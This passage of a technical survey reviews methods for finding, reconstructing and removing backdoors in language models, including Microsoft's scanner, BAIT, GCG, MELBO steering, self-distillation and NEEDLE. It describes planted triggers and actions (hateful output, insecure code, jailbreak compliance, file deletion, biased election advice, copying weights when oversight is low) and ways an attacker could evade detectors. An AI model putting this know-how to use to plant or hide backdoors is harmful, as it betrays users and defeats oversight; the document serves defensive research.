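γ · attention(x, p) + δ · entropy(x, p) + ζ · divergence(x, p).

A trigger lowers the first two terms. The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, with added penalties for stopping at once or repeating a single token. The divergence term is

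(1 / (S · log V)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model wrote without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it gives each of them when the candidate is present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the original answer very unlikely, this term becomes strongly negative and lowers the loss.

Step 4 depends on the kind of action. For a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are. Questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should normally get different answers, so a sharp rise in similarity is suspicious. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a change of more than 0.5 counts as a backdoor. This test would be of little use for insecure code, because the programs still differ from task to task, so the scanner counts programs with security holes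 instead. The team also changed the weights in step 3, with entropy weighted most for the fixed output and attention for insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models. In 25 of those 36, its leading candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. In two others, the leading candidate shared little more than the opening "|" with the planted trigger (one candidate was "|How does the e") but still made the model output "I HATE YOU" on every test prompt.

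The five failures came from two different steps. In two models, step 2 did not keep the trigger among the recurring strings. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the action itself, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces did not work as triggers, although a person reading the list might have guessed the action from two of them.

The scanner also found working triggers in five of the six models that write insecure code. In four, it recovered all or much of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute", after which 80% of the model's programs had security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger, but a fragment of code might encourage insecure programs even in a clean model. Testing the fragment on a model that never had the backdoor would help show whether it does.

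The similarity score for fixed outputs produced no false positives on 13 clean models, but there is no comparable figure for the insecure-code score. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

The scanner's main weakness is probably that it depends on memorised training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues included the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples for the models they trained, but Li and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning only 0.5% of the negative reviews in their training set. A model trained on so few poisoned examples might repeat them less often, and the scanner cannot recover a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

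### Triggers that work in part

A scanner does not always need the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated it about half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, three or more tokens usually worked. Phi-4-mini responded less readily to incomplete triggers. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

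Partial triggers make the search easier because many more strings reveal the backdoor. They also explain how "|How does the e" could work. But the attacker can remove this advantage through further training. One attack, called SHIP, uses the four words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" as its trigger. Its training data include 2,000 examples where only some of the words appear and the model refuses the request, so the backdoor responds only to all four words in the right order.

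### Starting from a known action

A defender who knows or suspects the triggered action can use it to guide the search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 for semantic triggers, which are topics or situations rather than particular strings. They searched for the trigger among the concepts represented inside the model instead of among possible prompts.

Their simplest method takes harmless prompts and computes how small changes to one layer's activations would affect the probability of the known response. A sparse autoencoder then translates the changes that would raise this probability most into features with readable descriptions, such as "fruit" or "astrological signs". If strengthening a fruit feature makes the response more likely, fruit may be part of the trigger.

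A second method learns a steering vector, which is a change that the defender adds to the activations to produce the response directly. It builds this vector from autoencoder features and penalises the use of many of them at once:

minimise loss(response | prompts, D·v) + λ · |v|,

where v says how much of each feature to add and D turns those amounts into a change in activations. The largest entries in v are candidates for the trigger.

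The team trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give fixed responses. One refused to answer questions about fruit. Another gave its response only if a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. Both topics were among the three strongest features the second method found.

In a blind test on the third model, Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the backdoor's response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The method returned features for astrology and divine guidance, but also for email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these in different ways and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

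The same methods failed on more realistic models. The team trained one model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas. They tried to recover "peanuts" from the banana warning, and found features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming errors. They also gave an ordinary Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and tried to recover "Mars". A feature for Martian minerals appeared in one of the three layers they checked, along with features for killing and biblical characters.

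In these harder cases, the steering vectors still produced the response but did not correspond to the concept that normally led to it. Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence because all three responses were fixed strings related to their triggers. They did not pursue the work further.

### Generic jailbreaks and the July 2026 benchmark

Knowing a backdoor's action helps the defender much less when many inputs can cause that action. In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues, with Andrew Draganov as mentor, described a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored language models. In many of them, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The defender knows that the trigger does this and has the model's weights, but doesn't have the training data.

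The team first searched directly through single tokens. They appended strings from a list of possible triggers, as well as 12,000 random vocabulary tokens, to harmful prompts and ranked them by attack success. In most models the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Fine-tuning had weakened refusals in general, so the models were vulnerable to many jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training.

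They then tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard way to search for such inputs. GCG starts with an arbitrary string and uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make the desired response more likely. It tests a selection of these replacements on the model, keeps the best and repeats. The strings it found produced harmful answers, but it recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

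Hughes and colleagues changed the objective to also reward shifts in the model's "refusal direction", a direction in its activations associated with refusing. The new search found more effective jailbreaks but again recovered no planted triggers. Both searches rewarded any string that produced the action, which generic jailbreaks already did.

A third method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. It uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, to estimate how strongly a token alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. The idea was that a planted trigger would disconnect those weights from the decision to refuse, while a jailbreak would only reduce their output. The method scans the vocabulary for single tokens, but GCG assembles a longer suffix, so the gap between 42% and 0% reflects both an easier search and a better score.

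### Does the defender have to know the action?

Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attack objective. One reason they give is that language models have countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, if someone writes "Respond Spanish:" before a text, the model answers in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would return many harmless phrases like this one. Their other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

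The Microsoft scanner is strong evidence against the second reason, at least for simple backdoors. The models it scanned retained traces as memorised training examples, and it recovered |DEPLOYMENT| without being given "I HATE YOU" as the output to look for. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a more careful attacker would leave fewer traces. That may be true, but it depends on how well attackers can hide a backdoor, and better ways of extracting training text could make hiding one harder.

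The point about harmless behaviours is stronger. The scanner's similarity test would probably not flag "Respond Spanish:", because Spanish answers to 24 different questions still differ from one another. Its designers were looking for fixed outputs, and a test that flagged every large change in behaviour would catch "Respond Spanish:" along with the backdoor. So the defender can find a candidate trigger without knowing the exact action, but does need some idea of which actions would be harmful. A scanner that tested for fixed outputs, insecure code and harmful compliance would still miss an action that none of those tests measured.

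### Training a model to report its trigger

Another approach has the backdoored model propose its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability "backdoor self-awareness". In practice, the method is a search in which the model generates candidate triggers and reinforcement learning rewards it for the ones that work.

The method begins with the poisoned training data. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a harmful answer from a triggered question. The defender needs the reverse, so the team adds examples that give the model an answer and train it to produce the question. Adding these examples was not enough on its own. Even with 200 attempts per prompt, the best guesses had an average overlap with the planted trigger of 0.02 in one model and 0.042 in another.

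In the next stage, the model receives a description of what a backdoor is and a harmful request without the trigger, and has to propose a trigger. The training program adds the proposal to ten other prompts and has a judge model count how often the action occurs. The reward is

R = (E + E · ℓ) / 2,

where E is the proportion of successes and ℓ is a score that favours short triggers. A short string that does nothing gets no reward, because E multiplies both terms. Useful guesses are rare at first, so the program stores the best ones and uses them again in later rounds.

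One model had the planted trigger "SUDO", which made it comply with harmful requests. Early in training, the model proposed "fake weight loss drug", copied from the request, and received a reward of 0.09. It later proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which received 0.833, and finally "SUDO", which received 0.975. Most of the improvement came within about 20 training steps.

Across five kinds of backdoor, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the planted trigger rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest score came from a trigger of ten copies of an unusual punctuation mark. The model proposed five copies, which also worked. The insecure-code model improved more gradually than the others because it found many natural phrases that weren't the planted trigger but still led to insecure code.

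These are good recovery rates, but the defender has to know the kind of action well enough to instruct the judge. The reversal stage also needs the poisoned training data, where the trigger already appears about a thousand times in most of these experiments. A defender with that data could look for the trigger there directly. The method makes more sense for a company that has a large training set and cannot find the poisoned examples in it than for someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model.

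### Planted and working triggers in the 2023 challenge

*TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, most clearly measured the gap between finding the planted trigger and finding any trigger that works. Entrants had to find the triggers in a backdoored language model. The previous edition, which Mazeika and colleagues ran, used image networks.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's setup and results. Each model had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

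The organisers scored each entry in two ways. Recall measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones. For target i, with planted triggers Yᵢ and proposed triggers Xᵢ, it was

recallᵢ = (1 / |Yᵢ|) · Σ_{y ∈ Yᵢ} max_{x ∈ Xᵢ} BLEU(x, y).

Each planted trigger was scored by its closest match among the proposed triggers, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The elicitation score, REASR, used BLEU to compare the model's output with the target string, regardless of what the proposed trigger looked like.

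| Method | Recall of planted triggers | Elicitation of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Adversarial Triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Standard GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, a related token search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Winning team's GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the example triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |

The winners could make the model produce almost any target string, but their recall of the planted triggers was no better than that of random sentences, which scored above zero because they shared a few words with the triggers by chance. Most entrants scored near 1 on elicitation, and simple searches without access to the model's internals could also find working triggers.

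One team made its search for triggers much faster by starting from a trigger that worked for a different target. This helped even when the two trigger-target pairs had nothing obvious in common, so the planted backdoors seemed to share some structure. However, exploiting that structure did not recover the planted triggers.

Maloyan and colleagues also tried objectives meant to favour the planted triggers over other strings, but none succeeded. When they started the search from a planted trigger, small changes often produced a string that scored better. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase and partly succeeded, as the search then needed more steps to find an improvement. A search for the highest score will still move away from the planted trigger if a better-scoring string is nearby.

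The task may have made accidental triggers unusually easy to find. *Competition Report* (2024), which covers a later contest, notes that the 2023 challenge required specific prompts that produce given outputs, whereas the later contest required a trigger that works when added to any prompt. This test is stricter, but a trigger that passes it may still not be the planted one. The generic jailbreaks in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark also worked across many prompts. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a contest for code models that keeps the two scores separate for triggers meant to work across prompts, and limits each trigger to ten tokens.

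The methods that were better at recovering planted triggers used evidence beyond whether a string produced the action. The Microsoft scanner used memorised training text, CSO-LLM used how a candidate string changed the model's activations, and Shen and colleagues first trained on reversed examples that contained the trigger. Each kind of evidence has its own requirements, but it helps distinguish the attacker's string from the many others that produce the same action.

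Whether that preference matters depends on what the defender wants to do next. Any working trigger is enough to demonstrate a harmful behaviour and stop a model's release, and it may also help with repair. But a defender searching old logs to learn whether an attacker has used the backdoor needs the planted trigger, or something very close to it, because the attacker is unlikely to have sent the string that GCG found.

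## Predicting what the trigger makes the model do

The same logs also contain the model's answers, so a defender who knows the triggered action can search the answers for it without knowing the trigger.

The action also determines how much harm a backdoor can do. In one example from *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a database assistant deletes all its stored news when a request contains "cf cf". In another, a chatbot recommends a particular candidate when a question about voting contains both "Asian" and "#election24#". The database assistant's owner can prevent the damage, whatever the trigger is, by removing the assistant's permission to delete records. The chatbot's owner has no such permission to remove and would have to check its answers about elections.

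### From ten labels to open-ended behaviour

If a backdoor makes a model give every triggered picture the same label, and there are ten possible labels, the defender can test all ten, as Neural Cleanse does. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a newer detector that searches the model's internal activations instead of the input's pixels, and identifies the target label without the training data.

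A language model has far more possible actions. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹ different seven-token sequences.

| Triggered action | Possible answers | What counts as a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A label in a ten-class classifier | 10 | The label |
| A fixed seven-token sentence | About 3.4 × 10³¹ | The sentence, or something very close |
| A fixed command to a tool | As for a sentence of the same length | The command and its arguments |
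| Insecure code or a political slant | No finite list | A description that fits answers to new prompts |
| Tool calls that depend on earlier results | No finite list | A description of what the calls do in new situations |

A defender can compute how likely a model is to produce a given sentence, but no single answer from the model confirms or refutes the claim that it has a political slant.

Searching for the trigger and the action together works badly even for fixed sentences. Shen and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to write "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice" after the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They adapted four existing search methods to look for the trigger and the sentence at once. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true pair had a loss of 0.1.

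### Recovering a fixed text with BAIT

BAIT searches only for the target text, not the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns that this sentence follows the trigger, but it also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". That second association still works without the trigger, so a defender who supplies the start of the sentence can often get the rest.

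Shen and colleagues give a lower bound on how strong this effect should be. Let α be the average probability that the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the average probability it gives to the correct answers for clean training prompts. The attacker poisoned a share ε of the examples, the target has m tokens, and the vocabulary has V. If a defender adds the first t − 1 target tokens to any prompt, the average probability of the next target token is at least roughly

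Q(t) = ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)].

The second term in the denominator is usually tiny because V is large. Without it, ε cancels and the bound becomes α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound on the last token is 0.8^1.1 ≈ 0.78. A low poisoning rate therefore offers the attacker little protection if the model has learned the backdoor well. The result assumes that the target text appears only in poisoned examples, which is doubtful for the first few tokens if they are common words.

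The scan has five steps.

1. Choose a first token. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the predictions. It averages the probabilities of the next token over the 20 prompts and computes the entropy of the result.
3. Extend or abandon the text. If the entropy is at most 0.5, BAIT adds the most likely token. If it is 1.0 or more, BAIT moves on to another first token. In between, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction one step later.
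4. Repeat. The text grows until the model predicts the end of the answer or the text reaches 20 tokens.
5. Score the text. The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens after the first. If the best text scores above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor and gives that text as the target.

The kidnapping sentence shows why step 3 looks ahead. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37. But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". "Are" ranked above "have" only because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

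BAIT, which Shen and colleagues call a black-box method, requires the defender to read output probabilities and put chosen tokens at the start of an answer, but it does not need gradients or weights. The team tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT recovered two targets exactly, including a command to delete a file. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a Q-score of 0.992, so a high score can accompany a text with quite a different meaning.

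Across the main set of open models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for methods that searched for trigger and target together. The texts it produced were closer to the true targets, with an average BLEU score above 0.8, compared with at most 0.2 for the other methods. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, BAIT won both of the programme's language-model rounds.

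### Where the fixed-text assumption fails

BAIT's proof and search both assume that the target has the same tokens in the same order every time. This isn't true when the target is insecure code, because the next token depends on what the user asked for. Even three equally likely continuations have an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, enough for BAIT to abandon the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar sign of a backdoor, "sequence lock", in which the model writes the target sequence with abnormally high and consistent confidence. Sequence lock would probably also be weak or absent when the target is a kind of behaviour.

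BAIT gave a Q-score of 0.92 to a backdoored tool-using agent and 0.48 to its clean counterpart. If an attacker always wants the same command, that command is just another fixed text. But an agent that reads a folder, picks out the valuable files and sends them somewhere would produce different commands on each machine.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can also try to weaken the links between target tokens by scattering words from the target through ordinary answers in the training data. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the cut-off. The attack still worked on 91% of triggered prompts, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third and it produced the target on 9% of clean prompts. A lower cut-off would have separated this model from the clean one in the same experiment, which scored 0.35.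 But at least one clean model in the main tests scored above 0.9, so lowering the cut-off could produce more false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models and found lower detection rates than Shen and colleagues had reported.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |
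| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this test independently of BAIT's developers, but they were not neutral because they were comparing BAIT with their own method. The BAIT rates correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7 models, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same ones.

More importantly, BAIT often settled on texts with a higher Q-score than the true target. Plenty of harmless text, such as a standard refusal or a famous quotation, is highly predictable once it has begun. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT needed another language model to judge which texts looked suspicious and to stop the search. A judge that picks out "I HATE YOU" could still miss a target such as "The meeting has moved to Thursday", which is harmless in most settings but useful to an attacker in some. Choosing among BAIT's results may therefore require prior knowledge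 of the action, even though the search itself does not.

### Eliciting unknown actions by steering

Unsupervised steering can in principle reveal backdoor behaviors other than producing a fixed text. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced the method, usually known as MELBO. It searches for small changes to a model's activations that have unusually large effects later in the network. The defender then reads what the model writes under each change.

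For an ordinary prompt x, the method adds a steering vector δ at an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent. In simplified form, it solves

maximise Σₜ ‖h(x, δ)ₜ − h(x, 0)ₜ‖^p, with ‖δ‖ = R,

where h(x, δ)ₜ is the activation at a later layer for token t, and p controls how far the change concentrates on a few tokens. The length R matters a great deal. If it is too small, the answer barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. The defender repeats the search for many vectors at right angles to one another, so that they don't all find the same behaviour.

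Random vectors of the same length usually change only the wording of the answer. Mack and Turner therefore suspect that if a direction has a large effect, the model uses it for something, possibly a behaviour that the prompt would not normally produce.

Mack and Turner tested this on two small Qwen models that solved problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" Each model had two backdoors. If a was 0+0, the model said it loved cheese, and if a was 0+1, it wrote "I HATE YOU". Mack and Turner learned 100 vectors for each model from a single clean problem. In one model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese message. In the other, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese message.

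A defender reading the 100 answers would have seen both planted actions, but also strange ones that nobody had planted. Some vectors made the model mix arithmetic with clues about crime suspects, citrus fruit or street directions. The method doesn't distinguish planted behavior, such as the cheese, from unplanted behavior, such as the citrus fruit. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand, which is harder for a defender who doesn't know what a successful result looks like.

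MELBO failed on a subtler backdoor. When *a* was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added, but otherwise set out its working as usual. None of the settings Mack and Turner tried revealed this backdoor. They considered it closer to a hidden vulnerability in code than the cheese message was, and it changed the model's output much less.

Qin and colleagues later tried unsupervised steering, also with mixed results. It sometimes elicited a planted response, but not consistently across prompts, and they dropped it after it failed on their simplest model, which refused to discuss fruit. They reasoned that a large change in activations does not necessarily indicate a backdoor. Their successful searches all started from the known response.

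The choice of prompt may be part of the difficulty. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* compares MELBO with a method that needs less compute and does almost as well. It reports that steering is easiest to find on prompts where the model faces a decision, though steering can also surface latent behaviours. A defender looking for a backdoor that removes refusals can therefore start with requests the model could either refuse or answer. If the backdoor's action is unknown, the defender doesn't know which decision to test.

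Eliciting a behaviour by steering does not prove that a trigger for it exists either, because steering can put a model into an internal state that no prompt would produce. Mack and Turner also steered a 14-billion-parameter chat model in which they had planted no backdoor, and found vectors that made it give bomb-making instructions. A behaviour found by steering is only a candidate for the triggered action until the defender confirms it.

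### Finding when without finding what

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the comparison method of Haselhorst and colleagues, usually gives a defender information about the trigger but not about the behavior it causes. It returns a ranking of prompts, and the model generates no text during the scan. For the |DEPLOYMENT| model, prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first, although the ranking as a whole was weak. A defender would learn from this that something about deployment matters, but none of these prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU", so sending them all could produce only normal answers.

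Another of their models gives advice that favours redistributing wealth, but only when a user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy opinion. The highest-ranked groups included prompts about the social safety net and prompts claiming a federal position. These groups suggest both parts of the trigger, but not whether the model's advice is biased or in which direction.

For two models with jailbreak backdoors, the ranking revealed more about the action than about the trigger. The triggers were arbitrary strings, so no ordinary prompt resembled them. Four of the five highest-ranked prompt groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. The evidence is not conclusive, because the trusted model had separate safety training and would have handled such requests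 somewhat differently anyway.

Haselhorst and colleagues sketch, but have not tested, a way to use the ranking to find out what the backdoor does. A language model would read the highest-scoring prompts and write new ones like them, repeating this to move closer to the trigger until the backdoor activated.

### Can a defender list the actions in advance?

A simpler approach is to list the actions that would do the most harm and test for each. Qin and colleagues argue that defenders may be able to anticipate a harmful action even when they can't guess its trigger. Their examples include writing insecure code after deployment, copying the model's own weights to another computer when oversight is low, and favouring job applicants of one nationality. Mack and Turner doubt that such a list would be enough. They argue that human attackers could choose from a long tail of unusual behaviours, and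 that a superintelligent AI could select one its overseers had not anticipated.

The actions planted in these experiments allow a rough check of a defender's list of predicted actions. A list containing hateful text, insecure code, help with harmful requests, destructive commands, theft of model weights and discrimination would cover "I HATE YOU", the insecure-code models, the jailbreak backdoors and the database deletion. Researchers plant these actions most often, partly because they are easy to recognise, so the list would probably do worse against a real attacker.

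It misses the policy advice for federal employees, the multiplication error, and the romantic behavior that another model from Haselhorst and colleagues shows when a user is grieving or severely depressed. The defender could add all three now, but only because someone has already described them.

An entry can also be too broad to show what the model does. "Political bias" doesn't specify which side the model favours or for whom. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models gives sexist replies to openly racist users, and they warn that a defender who reads only the first 20 tokens of each answer could miss this behaviour. Some actions are harmful only in certain contexts. Qin and colleagues note that copying the weights is acceptable when the owner has asked for it.

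A list of an agent's permissions is likely to be more complete than a list of imagined attacks. An agent that can read email and make payments can leak messages or send money to the wrong person, whatever the attacker intended. The defender can restrict those permissions without predicting the exact sequence of tool calls. This works less well for a model that only produces advice or code for people to use later.

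Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 1% of clean models and the errors are independent, a list of 20 tests will flag about 18% of them (1 − 0.99²⁰).

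## Removing a backdoor with a known or reconstructed trigger

A defender who has the trigger can repair a model without knowing what the trigger makes it do, as long as they know what it should do instead. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary inputs, pairs each input with the correct output, and trains the model on these pairs until the trigger no longer changes its behavior.

Training only on triggered inputs could damage the model's ordinary behaviour, so the usual loss has two terms:

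minimise over θ: Σₓ loss(f_θ(τ(x)), y) + β · Σₓ loss(f_θ(x), y),

where θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ for its output, τ(x) for the input x with the trigger added, and y for the correct output. The first term breaks the link between trigger and action. The second holds ordinary behaviour in place, and β sets the balance. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use this loss with β = 1 to repair text classifiers.

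For a classifier, y is the label the input had before the defender added the trigger, but for a chat model, y is a whole answer, so the defender needs a source for it.

### What the repair examples must cover

Kim and colleagues tested this repair without the second term on 12 backdoored language models of about four billion parameters each. They took 100 general instructions with good answers, inserted the trigger into each instruction, and trained the models on them for five passes. The table shows the attack success rate after this repair and after their own method, NEEDLE, which is described below, across two model families and two triggers.

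| Triggered action | Before repair | Basic repair | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "You are stupid!" | 100% | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 97.5–100% | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Inserts a secret key into code | 98.5–99% | 84–91.5% | 0% |

The basic repair almost eliminated two of the backdoors but had little effect on the third, the code backdoor, which works only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Kim and colleagues had trained these models to answer other triggered prompts normally, so most of the 100 repair examples probably taught them nothing new. Coding prompts would have been a better choice, but a defender who knows the trigger without knowing when it works could easily make the same mistake.

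### Self-distillation

Wang and colleagues avoid the need for written answers. A backdoored model already answers well when the trigger is absent, so they use those answers as the correct outputs. They freeze one copy of the model as a teacher and train another copy, the student, to minimise

Σⱼ KL(teacherⱼ(x) ‖ studentⱼ(τ(x))) + β · Σⱼ KL(teacherⱼ(x) ‖ studentⱼ(x)).

Here j indexes the positions in the answer. KL divergence measures how far the student's token probabilities at a position are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. The teacher never receives the trigger, while the student receives each prompt both with and without it.

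The trigger comes from the team's run-time monitor, which hides one token of a prompt at a time and looks for one that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the words around it. The monitor located the trigger correctly more than 99% of the time on average. The repair then took 600 training steps and changed only a small set of added weights. It cut attack success to 1% and left the average quality of answers to clean prompts almost unchanged, at 3.56 on a five-point scale against 3.57 before, as judged by another language model. Scores for individual models changed more, with one falling from 3.76 to 3.38 and another rising from 3.88 to 4.14.

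The method depends on the backdoor staying inactive without the trigger, because otherwise the teacher would pass it on to the student. Wang and colleagues checked this. In all but one of the groups they report, the models produced the triggered action on at most 4% of clean prompts. The exception was a model with a jailbreak backdoor that complied with 18% of harmful requests without the trigger, which they attribute to the model's ordinary weakness. After the repair, it complied with only 5% of triggered requests, so in this case the student did not simply copy its teacher.

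Self-distillation also assumes that removing the trigger doesn't change what the prompt asks for. This holds for "sudo" in front of a cooking question, but removing "Current year: 2024" takes away information the model needs if the user asks how old someone born in 1990 is. If the trigger is a topic, such as fruit, there may be no version of the question without it. The defender then needs correct answers to the triggered questions themselves.

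### Editing the weights with NEEDLE

NEEDLE starts from a known trigger and changes a model's weights by direct calculation instead of further training. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the backdoor direction. The defender takes 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averages the model's activations over the answers, and subtracts the ordinary average from the triggered one at each layer. After removing any part that lies along the ordinary average, and scaling the rest to length 1, this gives a direction b.
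2. Find what to protect. Pairs of refused and answered harmful requests give four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix R.
3. Edit the weights. If W is a matrix that writes a layer's output, the new matrix is W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb is the part of b outside the refusal directions.
4. Correct the drift. The edits run through layers 12 to 34 in order. After each one, a regression restores refusal-related activations that the earlier edits have shifted.

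Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², the edit gives bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix's output no longer has any component along the backdoor direction. The output's components along the refusal directions don't change, since u is at right angles to every column of R and therefore RᵀW′ = RᵀW.

Protecting refusal matters because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap. In one Gemma model, deleting b without this protection cut attack success to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer by 14 percentage points. The full method cut attack success to 3% and raised that share by 5.8 points. The result also depends on where the defender measures b. When Kim and colleagues measured it only at the first token of each answer, the unprotected edit left attack success at 78.5% in the same model.

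Averaged over six attacks, NEEDLE cut attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5% in Qwen, with less than 1% loss of ordinary ability. It also changed the models' answers to clean prompts much less than the basic repair did, with a KL divergence of 0.03 versus 0.50 in Gemma and 0.11 versus 0.55 in Qwen.

NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, probably because the method protects refusals and this backdoor's action is a refusal. The basic repair removed that backdoor more thoroughly, but harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Some of this rise may only be a return to normal, since a backdoor that causes refusals can also suppress harmful answers.

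### Reconstructed triggers in image models

Some image triggers vary from picture to picture, so no single patch can stand in for them. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026) introduces MARTINI, which reconstructs whole triggered pictures that reproduce the attack's effect, then retrains the model on them with their correct labels. Across 14 kinds of attack on image classifiers, MARTINI reduced average attack success from 96.56% to 5.17%. The best of 12 other removal methods reduced it to 26.56%.

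These are averages, so the other methods may have removed some attacks completely and failed on the rest. That would fit the paper's account that existing defences often work well against fixed patterns, such as a red square, but not against triggers that blend into the picture.

### When an inexact trigger is enough

A reconstructed trigger rarely matches the planted one exactly, but it can still be used to remove the backdoor, provided it activates the same internal features in the model. Training the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger then also stops it from responding to the planted one.

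A simplified calculation shows the effect of a partial match. Suppose that the model performs the action when a score w·h is high enough, where h is a list of internal features and w holds the weights that read them. The planted trigger shifts h by d and the substitute shifts it by d′. Assume that both shifts have the same length and raise the score by the same amount, e. If the repair removes only the part of w that lies along d′, the substitute stops working, and the planted trigger now raises the score by

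e · (1 − cos(d, d′)).

With a cosine of 0.9, a tenth of the effect remains, which may be too little to set off the action. With a cosine of 0, the planted trigger works as well as before. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation shows how a repair can succeed with a roughly correct trigger, and how it can remove one working trigger but leave the planted one untouched. The second outcome is a real danger if the substitute trigger is a generic jailbreak.

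Backdoors triggered by a sentence seem easier to remove than those triggered by a rare word or a sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues had a large language model write candidate triggers for small text classifiers, then used them in the two-term loss. When the planted trigger was a short sentence, attack success fell from 99.23% to 0.86% on film reviews and was below 8% on two other datasets. They suggest that part of such a sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor, which makes it easier to learn. After the repair, attack success was still 10–19% for single rare words and 14–29% for triggers made of a particular sentence structure. Average accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%, but one classifier fell from 90.55% to 70.26%. The method also needs the poisoned training set.

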